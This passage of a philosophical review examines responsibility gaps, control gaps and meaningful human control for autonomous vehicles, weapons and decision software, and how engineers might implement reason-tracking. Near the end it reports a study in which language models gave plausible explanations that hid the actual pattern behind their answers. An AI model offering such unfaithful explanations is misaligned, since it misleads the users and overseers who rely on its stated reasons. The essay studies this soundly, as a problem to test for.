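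Simpson and Müller accept that such cases are gaps. They use the term "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap" for cases where people die from a machine's failure and no one is to blame, and they claim that such a gap does not make it wrong to use the machine. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would simply call the deaths blameless, so the two pairs disagree here mainly about what to call a gap.

For autonomous weapons, Simpson and Müller set two conditions. Civilians must face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. Reducing the total number of deaths is not enough. They borrow an example from James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another reduces expected deaths to 11 by making one million people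 five times as likely to die as before. Simpson and Müller agree that the second policy is objectionable because those million people have no reason to accept it.

The same reasoning could apply to the taxis. Suppose they kill half as many pedestrians as human drivers do, but kill more people in wheelchairs. A wheelchair user could reasonably object, even though the streets are safer on average.

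It is harder to say how strict the standard should be. If a sensor that could see through steam would double the price of each taxi, the company might be excused for leaving it out under the reasoning about the bridge, but not under the condition that risk be as low as technology allows. One reason to be stricter about weapons, according to Simpson and Müller, is that civilians neither consent to them nor use them, whereas people who cross a bridge do both. Marek's position is closer to the civilian's, since he had not agreed to share the road with driverless taxis. Simpson and Müller think public authorities have a duty to regulate such risks, so officials who neglect that duty can also be to blame.

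### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp propose worrying about control gaps instead of responsibility gaps. In their 2024 definition, an agent has a control gap when its causal control over what it does is less than the moral control it ought to have, or at least to imitate. Moral control is their more neutral name for what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control, the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Today's machines lack that ability, but designers can build them to behave as if they had it, for example by making a self-driving taxi stop for pedestrians even though it doesn't care about them.

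How much control a machine needs depends on risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare a drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. The drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes other people to an unacceptable risk, while the sober driver has no control gap, however tragic the result. They add that the acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, because we may forgive failings that are part of being human. A driverless taxi that is slightly safer than an average driver could therefore still have a control gap.

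A control gap can exist before anyone is harmed. A drunk driver who gets home safely had one throughout the drive. The careless company's taxis had one whenever they drove through steam, while the careful company's taxis may not have had one even on the morning they killed Marek. A practical advantage of the concept is that inspectors can look for control gaps before anyone dies.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks conclude that there is a "duty of moral control", a duty to prevent control gaps or close any that arise. They call it a second-order duty because it concerns whether an agent is in a position to fulfil its other duties, and they compare it with van den Hoven's meta-task responsibility. For a machine, the duty falls on its enablers. Designers and manufacturers are responsible for how it works, and regulators for whether and where people may use it. Enablers who neglect the duty are directly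 to blame for the control gap and indirectly for any accident it causes.

They describe four ways to close a control gap. Two give the machine more control, and two reduce the risk so that the machine needs less.

| Method | How it works | How it might apply to the taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | The machine itself becomes able to respond to moral reasons. | The software understands why it matters not to hit people. |
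| Meaningful human control | Operators understand the machine and can improve its decisions. | A remote supervisor notices the steam and slows the taxi. |
| Safety engineering | Barriers prevent accidents or limit the damage. | The taxi slows down by itself whenever its sensors disagree. |
| Social control | Rules or institutions limit where and how people use the machine. | The city bans the taxis from steamy streets in winter. |

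Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give meaningful human control a narrower role than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory does. They mainly have in mind operators of partly autonomous machines. On the broader theory, a speed limit or a separate lane can also help a socio-technical system track human reasons, so safety engineering and social control could be ways of achieving meaningful human control.

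Their claim that a machine's control gap will be due to a failure by its enablers seems too strong. The careful company might learn after five years that its taxis are unusually dangerous to wheelchair users, even though the taxis had passed every reasonable test. They would have had a control gap all along, yet everybody might have a good excuse. This is a reason to separate control from blame, because the company must fix the taxis now whether or not anyone was at fault.

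In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) suggested replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment is a problem with how control is distributed. Suppose somebody at the careless company closed the reports about steam, but the records are lost and six managers accuse one another. This is an epistemic gap, because somebody is to blame but is hard to identify. Better records would help identify the culprit, but they would not give anyone the power to slow the taxis.

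Epistemic gaps may be common. In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, de Jong (2019) argues that worries about automated cars remain justified when many people are involved without clearly working together, because it often stays unclear who is responsible. But for anyone who agrees with Matthias, Veluwenkamp's proposal addresses a different problem. Matthias thought that nobody was responsible for some harms, which no investigation could change.

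### Does anger show that someone is responsible?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, had already denied that technology creates such gaps. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises part of Tigard's argument in a form close to the later dilemma. If a machine is not a suitable target of blame, either somebody can trace responsibility to a human, who is then the culprit, or nobody can, and the demand for a culprit is mistaken. More controversially, Tigard suggests that it may be appropriate to hold some machines responsible in some ways.

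Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think the dispute has made little progress because the participants start from different theories of responsibility. Many assume that a person is responsible because of facts about her, such as how much control she had, and that other people's blame should depend on those facts. The alternative goes back to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", which gave a central role to "reactive attitudes", feelings such as resentment towards those who treat us badly. On one influential reading, to be responsible just is to be someone towards whom people tend to have such feelings under certain conditions.

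Oimann and Tollon place Sparrow in the first camp and Tigard in the second. They found nobody who based responsibility on reactive attitudes and also believed in responsibility gaps. This makes sense because a philosopher who thinks responsibility depends on human practices can expect those practices to adapt to new machines.

The second theory also has a problem. Oimann and Tollon cite a growing number of psychological studies in which people attributed moral responsibility to robots. If blame makes its target responsible, perhaps the robots are responsible. Defenders of the theory usually reply that the feeling must also be fitting. Oimann and Tollon give the example of someone who fears a long brown shape in the water because she thinks it is a snake. Her fear is rational, but it is not fitting if the shape is a piece of wood. Marek's widow might likewise be furious with the taxi. Her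 anger would be understandable, but it would not show that the taxi or anyone else was to blame.

### Are some gaps welcome?

Danaher argues that even a real gap can be good. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and every option leaves one unmet. His example is a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. People can pretend that such a choice is not tragic, make it and live with the consequences, or hand it to somebody else, which only moves the distress to that person. A machine does not suffer, so Danaher thinks delegating the choice to a machine can sometimes relieve people of a burden that nobody should have to bear. The benefit depends on people not looking for a human to hold responsible afterwards.

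If tragic choices exist, they also cast doubt on the argument that responsibility gaps are incoherent. Some philosophers object that the doctor cannot have a duty to save both patients, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Danaher, following Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams, thinks this objection does not remove the conflict. Someone who agrees might also doubt the principle that people have reasons to do only what is possible.

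Danaher argues that people should delegate only tragic choices, and only to a system they are confident is reliable and takes the competing values into account. He also worries that people who delegate too much will lose the ability to make moral decisions.

Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation does not remove responsibility. If hospital managers let software divide their budget between treatments, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate can be fully justified even when the choice itself leaves some obligation unmet. He adds that people arguably should not be held responsible for the outcomes of tragic choices even when they make them personally. But this answer makes it less clear that using the machine creates a gap in culpability, because if the managers would have deserved no blame for making the choice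 themselves, delegating it did not remove any.

The machine might remove the duty to make the choice, and Danaher says that much of the value lies in removing it. But somebody must still check that the system is reliable, so active responsibility cannot disappear completely.

Companies may also describe ordinary failures as tragic choices. Danaher discusses the complaint that Facebook used the complexity of its algorithms to avoid responsibility for antisemitic advertising categories, although it controlled the algorithms and made money from the advertisements. He accepts that people may abuse his argument in this way. In Marek's case, the choice might be tragic if the taxi could avoid him only by hitting a cyclist, but closing safety reports unread is an ordinary failure.

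### What people can demand when nobody is to blame

The dilemma concerns blame. Even if it succeeds, Marek's widow may be entitled to money, an explanation and a promise that someone will make the taxis safer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject "deflationism", their term for the view that the responsibility gap is a false problem. They distinguish four gaps, so one can accept the dilemma about culpability and still worry about the other three.

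Compensation is the easiest of these to reconcile with scepticism. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* contrasts a person struck by lightning with a person hit by a drone. People choose to deploy drones and may create danger by doing so, and it can seem wrong if the drone's victim gets nothing. Simpson and Müller could agree, since they allow that a drug company may owe compensation for side effects even when it was justified in selling the drug. The careful taxi company could pay Marek's widow without admitting fault.

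Someone can also owe an explanation without being to blame. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, agree with Fischer and Ravizza that blame requires guidance control, but think other kinds of responsibility require less. Suppose a man slaps the woman he is talking to. She can fairly ask him why, because she has good reason to think he controlled his hand. If he explains that he has a condition that causes sudden seizures, he is not to blame, but her question was still appropriate. For the same reason, Marek's widow can ask the company why its taxi did not stop. If the company refuses to release its data, there is an accountability gap even if the data would have cleared everyone.

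An explanation may still not be enough. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) argues that victims partly make sense of what happened to them by adjusting their reactive attitudes, such as resentment. A victim may stop resenting a driver after learning that he swerved to avoid a child, or resent him more after learning that he was texting. A machine that seems to act but has no such motives can disrupt this process. The paper calls the harm of being unable to make sense of an event "hermeneutic harm" and argues that it can occur whether or not responsibility gaps are real.

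*Find the Gap* describes a related problem with the people behind the machine. Being responsible to someone normally involves being vulnerable to her, such as to her anger or her demand for an answer. Software is not vulnerable in this way, and large organisations often shield the people who could be from those they harm. Meeting the engineers might matter to Marek's widow even if they had done nothing wrong. The meeting would not refute the dilemma, but it would meet a need that the dilemma does not address.

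Van de Poel and Sand also think people can take on forward-looking responsibility for things they do not yet control, and then try to gain that control. They mention Greta Thunberg, who committed herself to preventing a climate disaster she could not prevent herself. A city official might decide to make the streets safe from driverless taxis before she has any right to inspect the company's data, and then campaign for that right. Van de Poel and Sand consider such commitments often admirable but not required. The case would be quite different if the city assigned her the job, denied her the data, and blamed her for the next death.

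### What would meaningful human control be for?

If the sceptics are right about blame, the main purpose of meaningful human control is to keep risk within acceptable limits. Tracking then matters most, since a taxi that responds reliably to the presence of people kills fewer of them. But human control is only one way to reduce risk. If automatic slowing would prevent more deaths than a remote supervisor, and the supervisor would add nothing to it, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have no reason to insist on the supervisor. Someone who agrees with Sparrow that a human must be responsible for each killing in war cannot give up human control for safety alone, because a safer weapon may still be unacceptable.

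Tracing would also still have a purpose. People who understand a system and know they must answer for it are better able to explain a death to the victim's family and to prevent the next one. Having such people can also affect whether anyone is to blame for a harm. Suppose three engineers at the taxi company each saw one report of a taxi failing to detect someone through steam, and each reasonably thought it was an isolated fault. Nobody compared the reports, and the company's founders had no reason to expect this problem. Marek's death might then be blameless. But if the company had given one well-trained person the job of comparing such reports and the authority to stop the taxis, she could have saved his life, and she would have been to blame for his death if she had ignored the reports.

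## Can a system be built to follow the relevant human reasons?

Meaningful human control depends on engineers being able to build systems that meet the tracking condition, whether the aim is to preserve blame or to reduce risk. The condition does not specify whose reasons a system should follow, or what it should do when those reasons conflict. Santoni de Sio and colleagues think society has to settle such questions, and that nobody can or should standardise the answers once and for all. But engineers writing software for cars need some answer now, and several researchers, most of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, have tried to provide one.

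### From the steering wheel to the law

A single action can have many reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, give the example of a car that steers right. Its driver may intend to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day, all of which help explain the turn. The paper arranges these reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons are simple and close in time to what the system does. Distal reasons are more general, often belong to people far from the car, and affect the system's behaviour only through more proximal ones.

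| Kind of reason | Example | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention (most proximal) | To steer straight on | The driver |
| Plan | To get home safely | The driver |
| Norm | To stop and help after an accident | Legislators |
| Value (most distal) | To protect life | Society as a whole |

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple procedure that a highly automated car could use to choose between reasons:

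1. Set aside every reason that conflicts with a more distal one.
2. Act on the most proximal reason that is left.

They illustrate it with Lucy, who is driving home on a foggy winter night. She dislikes technology, so she has left the autopilot off. She has not seen a wrecked car in her lane, and she does not brake. Her car beeps, cuts the engine and steers gently round the wreck.

At first, Lucy's intention to drive the car herself conflicts with no more distal reason, so the car lets her. (If the law banned manual driving in fog, the first rule would have excluded that intention.) At the wreck, her intention to carry straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the first rule excludes the intention. Her plan is now the most proximal reason left, and the car has to work out which manoeuvre will get her home safely.

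Her neighbour John comes the same way with his autopilot on. He knows he ought to stop and help but would rather go home, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over, and tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help. Lucy's car overrode a momentary intention to serve her own plan, whereas John's overrode his plan as well, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not necessarily recommending such a car. Their procedure puts safety and social rules before individual freedom, and a different one could give drivers more say.

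A reason's place on the scale is not the same as its importance. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver swerves across a solid white line to avoid her. The rule against crossing the line is more distal than the driver's intention, so the procedure seems to require the car to stay in its lane and hit the child. A designer can fix this by adding the protection of life as a still more distal reason, which excludes the rule about the line, but only because she already knows that a child matters more than a road marking. And if a motorcyclist is approaching in the other lane, protecting him and protecting the child are equally distal reasons, so the procedure gives no way to choose between them.

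The scale is more useful for finding what a system ignores. In 2016 a Tesla Model S on "autopilot" hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car responded well to proximal reasons, and it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it did not respond to a more distal reason, his plan to arrive safely. Its sensors missed the lorry, and when he ignored repeated warnings to take the wheel, it did not slow down and stop at the side of the road. As *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* puts it, proximal tracking can be "impeccable" while distal tracking fails. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase human control if it makes a car respond better to the relevant reasons.

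Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think a machine can follow people's reasons without understanding them, because designers can build in the right response. Lucy's car needs no information about Lucy, because its designers could safely assume that she would not want to hit a wreck. This works well for reasons that nearly everyone shares, but less well for reasons that differ between drivers, such as how much risk to accept to save ten minutes.

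### Scores for a cyclist, a driver and a policymaker

In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) represents people's reasons as numerical scores and tests the approach in simulation. In the simulation, an automated car is behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road and can overtake only by crossing into the other lane. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the cyclist wants to feel safe and comfortable, and the driver wants to arrive soon. The software gives each of them a satisfaction score between 0 and 1 and plans a new route if any score drops below 0.7.

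The driver's score, for example, stays at 1 until the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. After that it is e^(−0.2(t − 10)), where t is the total seconds within that distance, so it falls below 0.7 less than two seconds later. Suryana based the time and distance limits on studies of how cyclists and drivers behave.

Without the scores, the simulated car stayed behind the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. The policymaker's score never fell, but the driver's fell to zero. With the scores, the car planned a new route after about 11.5 seconds, crossed briefly into the other lane to overtake, and arrived in 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dipped during the manoeuvre and then recovered.

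Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's procedure would probably have kept the car behind the cyclist, because a traffic law is more distal than a driver's wish to hurry. Both methods are meant to implement tracking, but they lead to opposite results here. In Suryana's earlier research, experts on automated vehicles preferred the car to overtake gently and return promptly to its lane. The experts' preference is some evidence for overtaking, but a legislator might still want the car to obey the law.

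Suryana accepts that the scores can detect a conflict between people's reasons but not resolve it. The scores also leave out judgements that human drivers make, such as whether there is time to pass before an oncoming car arrives. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) go further by using scores to compare possible routes. Designers can adjust the weight of each person's reasons, and a "balance function" discourages routes that disregard anyone's reasons.

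### Should the car take a gambler to the casino?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's examples of reasons are mostly intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that a system should instead follow normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. A motivating reason, by contrast, is what moves a person to act, usually a belief together with a desire. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

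Both kinds of reason occur at every point on the proximity scale. Lucy's wish to carry straight on is a proximal motivating reason, while the wreck in front of her is a proximal normative reason to swerve. Veluwenkamp therefore wants to keep the scale but use it for normative reasons. His argument goes back to guidance control:

1. Theories of guidance control hold that a person lacks control if she cannot respond to reasons.
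2. A drug addict with irresistible desires lacks control.
3. But she does act on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes that taking it will give her a high.
4. So the reasons she fails to respond to must be normative, such as the fact that her life would be better if she stopped.
5. Tracking gets much of its plausibility from these theories, so it should concern normative reasons too.

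The argument fits the purpose of tracking, since a car shouldn't help an angry driver run somebody over. But it makes the engineer's job harder. She can find out what motivates people by asking or watching them, but she needs moral judgement to work out what they have good reason to do.

Kozlovski tests Veluwenkamp's view with the case of a gambling addict who orders his car to drive him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. This is a terrible decision, so a car that followed only normative reasons might refuse. Kozlovski finds it hard to accept that the car should refuse, although he thinks a car could sensibly refuse an order to drive over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge.

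Veluwenkamp could reply that respect for an adult's choices is itself a normative reason to drive the man to the casino. That would be convincing if he were an ordinary gambler betting his own money. It is less so here, because the money is meant for his child and because, in Veluwenkamp's own example, irresistible desires deprive an addict of control. A better reason for the car to obey is that it would need access to his bank account and medical history to refuse him, and a manufacturer that could refuse to take people to casinos could also refuse to take them to a bar or a political protest. So there can be good normative reasons for building a machine that ignores some normative reasons. The example doesn't refute Veluwenkamp's view, but somebody has to decide in advance which reasons the machine should consider.

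Veluwenkamp also argues that tracking cannot help to show who is responsible on moral theories that give everyone the same reasons. Suppose classical utilitarianism is true, and everyone's only moral reason is to bring about as much happiness as possible. The driver and the designer of a car then share that reason, so a car that responds to it is not thereby connected to one rather than the other. Veluwenkamp prefers to leave responsibility entirely to tracing. That would weaken the argument that the two conditions together prevent culpability gaps, because the argument relied on tracking to give particular people some control over the system. Tracking would still matter for the quality of what the system does.

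### Four properties an engineer can work on

Engineers already specify an "operational design domain" for an automated car, meaning the roads, weather and traffic in which it can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, propose adding a moral operational design domain, which covers where the system ought to operate and which moral reasons apply there. Their analogy is a hammer, which people can use as a weapon but ought to use only on nails. Kozlovski points out that such a domain could deal with the gambler. It could forbid the car to drive on lawns except in an emergency, and keep the software from evaluating the passenger's reasons for choosing a destination.

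Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider four properties necessary for meaningful human control, the first of which is an explicit moral domain. To define one, an engineer would model the places and people the system will encounter, and use past cases, interviews and workshops to learn which moral reasons are at stake. She would then build in limits, such as geofencing, which keeps a vehicle inside a mapped area, or "envelope protection", a technique from aviation that blocks any command that would take a machine outside its safe limits. Moral limits are the hardest to enforce, because people disagree about them and they are difficult to measure. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want humans to decide when a system may leave its domain, and whether to use the system at all.

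The second property is that people and machines have compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other's abilities. If a driver thinks the car is driving itself while its software is designed to leave the driving to her, nobody controls the car. Engineers have to decide what the person and the machine each need to represent. A car might need to represent only a pedestrian's position, or also the pedestrian's age and destination. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also discuss software that scores video interviews with job applicants for traits such as creativity. Its designers would have to find out what the employer and the applicants mean by "creativity" in that job, and check that the software measures the same thing.

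Third, people need the ability and the authority to control the system. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. An engineer would compare each role with what research on human performance shows people can do, and change the role, the training or the machine accordingly. If an employer saw the interview scores only after the selection was over, she would be responsible for a process she could not influence. Checking for this property would also have exposed the problem at the pump company, where an engineer understood the danger but had no authority to suspend sales.

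The fourth property links what the machine does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. A forward link exists if someone who makes a morally important decision knows at the time that she is responsible for it. A backward link exists if an investigator can start from something the system did and find the human decisions behind it. Here the engineer's job is mostly to record each design choice, the values behind it and who made it. At Uber, such a record might have shown who chose to delay emergency braking by one second, and whether they assumed the driver would be watching the road. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that this may require more than the original tracing condition, but argue that otherwise nobody could check whether a system meets it.

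They do not think the four properties are sufficient. Each comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The list is still useful because each property gives engineers something to do before anyone is harmed. But engineers cannot decide by themselves which moral reasons belong in the domain.

### Calvert's framework

Other people will have to help make that decision, and Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, offers a way to map them. At the centre of the map are the machine and its user, along with any remote supervisor. Around them are the designers and manufacturers, the people who train users, and the surroundings in which the machine works. Furthest out are government, regulators and society at large. To apply the framework to a particular system, a team would work through five steps:

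1. Identify the parts of the whole socio-technical system, and how close each is to the machine's operation.
2. List who or what controls the machine while it is running, and how they can improve.
3. List the more distant people and organisations that influence it, and how they can change it.
4. Follow the chain of control from each person to the machine, checking that she has the knowledge and ability she needs, and adding backups where necessary. This step covers tracing.
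5. Check that the machine behaves as people's reasons require. This step covers tracking.

Calvert pays particular attention to how a system changes after its release. Suppose cars like Lucy's start swerving to avoid plastic bags, and some crash. After public protests, a regulator might order the manufacturer to correct the software. Calvert calls this "explicit distal updating", because people at a distance decide to change it. In "implicit proximal updating", the user or the machine learns from experience, as when drivers notice the swerving and begin to hold the wheel more firmly.

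Both kinds of updating help keep a system in line with reasons that change over time. But Calvert is too optimistic in assuming that a vehicle that learns will get better at following human reasons. The learning infusion pumps became more dangerous with experience. A machine that learns in use can lose a response that testers verified before its release, so someone has to keep testing it.

The last of the five steps is the least developed. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, leaves the technical design of the software out of the framework, and says that people must define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. The map can show who might correct a car that fails to respond to an important reason, but engineers still have to work out how to make it respond.

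### When reasons do not settle the matter

Even if everyone agreed on which reasons count, those reasons might not determine what the system should do. Kozlovski's objection to existing accounts of tracking can be set out as follows:

1. To meet the tracking condition, a system must identify the relevant reasons, weigh them against each other and act on the result.
2. Often the reasons do not make one option better than another, and do not make them exactly equal either.
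3. In these cases, there is no fact about which option the reasons favour.
4. If a system gives each reason a numerical value and adds them up, one option will come first or there will be an exact tie.
5. So the numbers express a precision that the reasons do not have.

The crucial second step uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone is choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, adding £50 a year to the lawyer's salary would make law the better choice, and it seems absurd that £50 could settle the matter. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination". He thinks it is common, and more information or computing power would not remove it.

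He also mentions software that recommends which of two patients should receive an organ. Suppose a hospital's software gives each patient two scores out of 100, one for how much they would benefit and one for how long they have waited. Patient A gets 90 for benefit and 50 for waiting, and Patient B gets 60 and 82. If both criteria count equally, the software recommends B by 71 to 70. If benefit counts for 55 per cent and waiting for 45, it recommends A by 72 to 69.9. A life may depend on this five-point change in the weights, and no doctor or philosopher could show which pair of weights is correct.

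Kozlovski directs the objection partly at the proximity scale, assuming that each reason has a numerical proximity value. This is not quite fair, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only the relative position of reasons matters, and people can order things without a unit of measurement. Kozlovski also conflates how close a reason is to the machine's behaviour with how much it weighs. The scale's real difficulty is the case of the child and the motorcyclist, where an ordering gives no answer.

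The objection applies better to scores like Suryana's. The simulation uses the same formula to lower the policymaker's score for each metre the car is over the centre line and the driver's score for each extra second of waiting. Being about 1.8 metres over the line therefore counts as much as waiting about 1.8 seconds too long, since both bring a score down to 0.7. Suryana says designers can adjust these constants, but that does not make any particular conversion between metres and seconds correct.

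A system can respond to reasons, as tracking requires, without always finding a single best option. If the reasons permit giving the organ to either patient, software that chooses one of them, and never a third with a much weaker claim, has arguably followed the reasons as far as they can settle the choice. Kozlovski himself allows that for questions of blame it may be enough to know that a decision did not rest on bad reasons. The objection is stronger when the decision has to be explained. If B dies, his family will want to know why A got the organ. The doctor can truthfully say that A would have benefited more, but B had waited longer, and the doctor cannot say that benefit mattered more than waiting time.

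Kozlovski mentions three possible responses without developing any of them. One is to have the system detect such cases and flag them for a human. In the organ example, designers could run the calculation with every pair of weights that a reasonable person might defend, and have the system refer the case to a committee if the recipient changes. The committee's members could take responsibility for the choice and explain it to the families, even though there is no right answer for them to find. This would not help Lucy's car, which has to steer within a second or two. Kozlovski also notes that a system that constantly flagged cases would be of little use.

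Another response is to stipulate a sharper standard, which philosophers call precisification. If "benefit" could mean either extra years of life or extra years in good health, the health authority could choose one. The choice would be partly arbitrary, but the authority could make it publicly, in advance and for everyone, without regard to who the patients are. The doctor could then tell B's family which rule applied and who adopted it. This seems the best solution for machines that must act quickly or treat many people alike, provided that nobody presents the rule as a discovery about what matters most.

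The third response comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that when options are "on a par", a person can create a new reason for choosing one by committing herself to it. Someone who commits herself to the clarinet makes music the right career for her. The idea is attractive for choices about one's own life, but B has no obvious reason to accept that he should die because of somebody else's commitment. A hospital could publicly commit itself to favouring those who have waited longest, and its software could follow that, but in practice this would be much like stipulating a standard. If the software made the commitment, the decisive reason would not be a human one, so the system would not be tracking human reasons in that case.

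### What could count as "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition also requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". Demonstrating this is difficult because tracking covers situations that have never occurred, and testers can try only some of them. A poor choice of tests can hide a serious failure, as it did with the husky classifier.

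A system can pass every test and still fail often in use. If a car handles n randomly chosen situations without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 successful tests, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that met a million such situations a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the car will meet on the road, but testers cannot sample future road conditions.

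A different method is to prove how a system will behave for every possible input. Engineers can sometimes show mathematically that a pump's software will never order more than a set dose. But such proofs usually cover only how the software responds to what it has registered, which may differ from what is there. A proof that Uber's car always braked for anything it classified as a pedestrian would not have saved Elaine Herzberg, because the software never classified her as one.

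Testers can learn more from a limited number of trials by changing one detail at a time, as the testers at St Anne's did with patients' records, because this directly tests what the system would do if that detail were different. A narrow moral operational design domain also helps, because the fewer situations a system may enter, the larger the share that testers can cover. Once the system is in use, its records give further evidence. Suryana found in driving simulator experiments that behavioural data can reveal some aspects of tracking in particular events, but not whether anyone meets the tracing condition.

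"Verifiably" is more useful as a requirement that designers state beforehand which reasons the system should follow, where, and how often it may fail, and then publish evidence that other people can check. If it required showing how a system would respond in every relevant situation, no complex system or human driver would qualify. Even the more useful requirement is hard to meet. Calvert reports that researchers on certification have not settled how well an autonomous system must perform, and lack established methods of testing for both wrong actions and failures to act. In a proposition submitted with the dissertation, Suryana claims that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

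When the relevant reasons allow more than one option, an inspector has to check how the system chooses rather than whether it made the right choice. For the organ software, she could test that a patient's surname never affects the result, that more urgent need never moves a patient down the list, and that close cases go to the committee. She could not test whether A should have received the organ instead of B, because the reasons allowed either.

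## Can the responsible person know enough and act in time?

Tracing depends on people with limited attention and time. A driver who supervises an automated car, or a caseworker who approves a computer's recommendations, can take responsibility for the result only if she knows enough to recognise a mistake and can act before it does harm. Researchers have studied both abilities in cars, courts and laboratories. People often do worse than their job descriptions require, but their performance depends heavily on how someone else designed the job.

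### What does she need to understand?

Kozlovski explains that because the theory is vague about "understanding", people can adapt it to systems as different as software that screens job applicants and a program that takes notes for a doctor. Understanding might mean knowing a system's typical behaviour, for instance that its ranking of emergency patients matches the doctors' judgement nine times out of ten. Or it might mean knowing the system's limits, such as that it misjudges babies, or its inner workings, such as how it turns a patient's record into a place in the queue.

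People usually can't be blamed for a software error if they know only how the software typically behaves. A nurse who knows only that it is nearly always right has good reason to rely on it and no way to pick out the tenth patient. But blame often doesn't require knowing how the software works internally. The senior doctor at St Anne's, who has nurses assess babies without the software, doesn't need to know why it misjudges them. If she let it rank them anyway, her decision would be wrong because she would know that she was endangering them. Even an engineer who had read every line of the code at Millbrook could have failed to realise that the software put ambulance arrivals first, because nobody had looked for that pattern.

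A person can usually be blamed for relying on a system only if they knew its relevant limits, or had a fair chance to learn them, and could tell that one applied at the time. How much they need to know also depends on their role. Doctors need to know the system's limits, but the supplier's engineers may have to study its inner workings, since otherwise nobody would discover those limits.

Sometimes a person knows how often a system fails but not which of its recommendations are wrong, as was the case for the officers who approved Lavender's targets. Knowing the failure rate can make that person blameworthy for approving recommendations without reading them, but not for a particular mistake that a careful check would have missed.

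### Would an explanation be enough?

A common proposal is to make software's decisions explainable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take "explainability" to mean that a user can study and understand how a system turns inputs into outputs. They argue that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary to close responsibility gaps.

Explainability is not enough, because a very complex system may be understandable only after the event, to a few specialists with plenty of time. That does not mean anyone could have predicted what the system would do, or had the awareness and capacity to prevent it. Explaining an algorithm also does not explain the organisation around it. A benefits agency could publish every rule in its software, and a claimant might still not know which office had entered the wrong address in her file.

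People can be culpable for using a system even if they cannot explain how it works. For example, a commander can be culpable for knowingly deploying an unpredictable weapon. Similarly, a doctor may have no idea how a program reads scans, but she knows the limit that matters if she knows that it often fails on images from the hospital's oldest scanner.

This argument works better for culpability than for accountability. The doctor's patient may want to know why the program classed her scan as positive, and she cannot learn that from a list of the program's limits. Knowing a system's limits helps users decide whether to use it, while reasons for a single recommendation help them judge that recommendation and defend it to the person it affects. Baum and colleagues' proposal that decision support systems should give reasons is therefore compatible with Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's position. Kozlovski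 likewise regards explanations as a common and effective way to implement tracing, but warns against reducing tracing to them.

Explanations helped students spot the flaw in Ribeiro and colleagues' husky classifier, but an explanation helps only if it describes what influenced the output. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave language models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models often chose A on new questions as well, and wrote plausible step-by-step reasons that did not mention the pattern. On questions about social stereotypes, they sometimes gave the stereotyped answer and justified it on other grounds. Those models are long out of date, but a newer model's explanation still needs testing, even if it is fluent.

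An unfaithful explanation, one that misstates why the software made its recommendation, can be worse than none. A hiring manager who gets no explanation at least knows that he does not know why the software rejected an applicant. If the stated reason is that she lacks leadership experience, when her race made the difference, he may believe he has checked for discrimination. This gives him a better excuse but leaves her worse off. Responsibility may shift to whoever supplied the explanations without testing them. Such testing is not always difficult. A tester can change only the applicant's race in the record. If the recommendation changes but the stated reason is still leadership experience, the explanation is unfaithful.

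### What Tesla drivers know, and what they do

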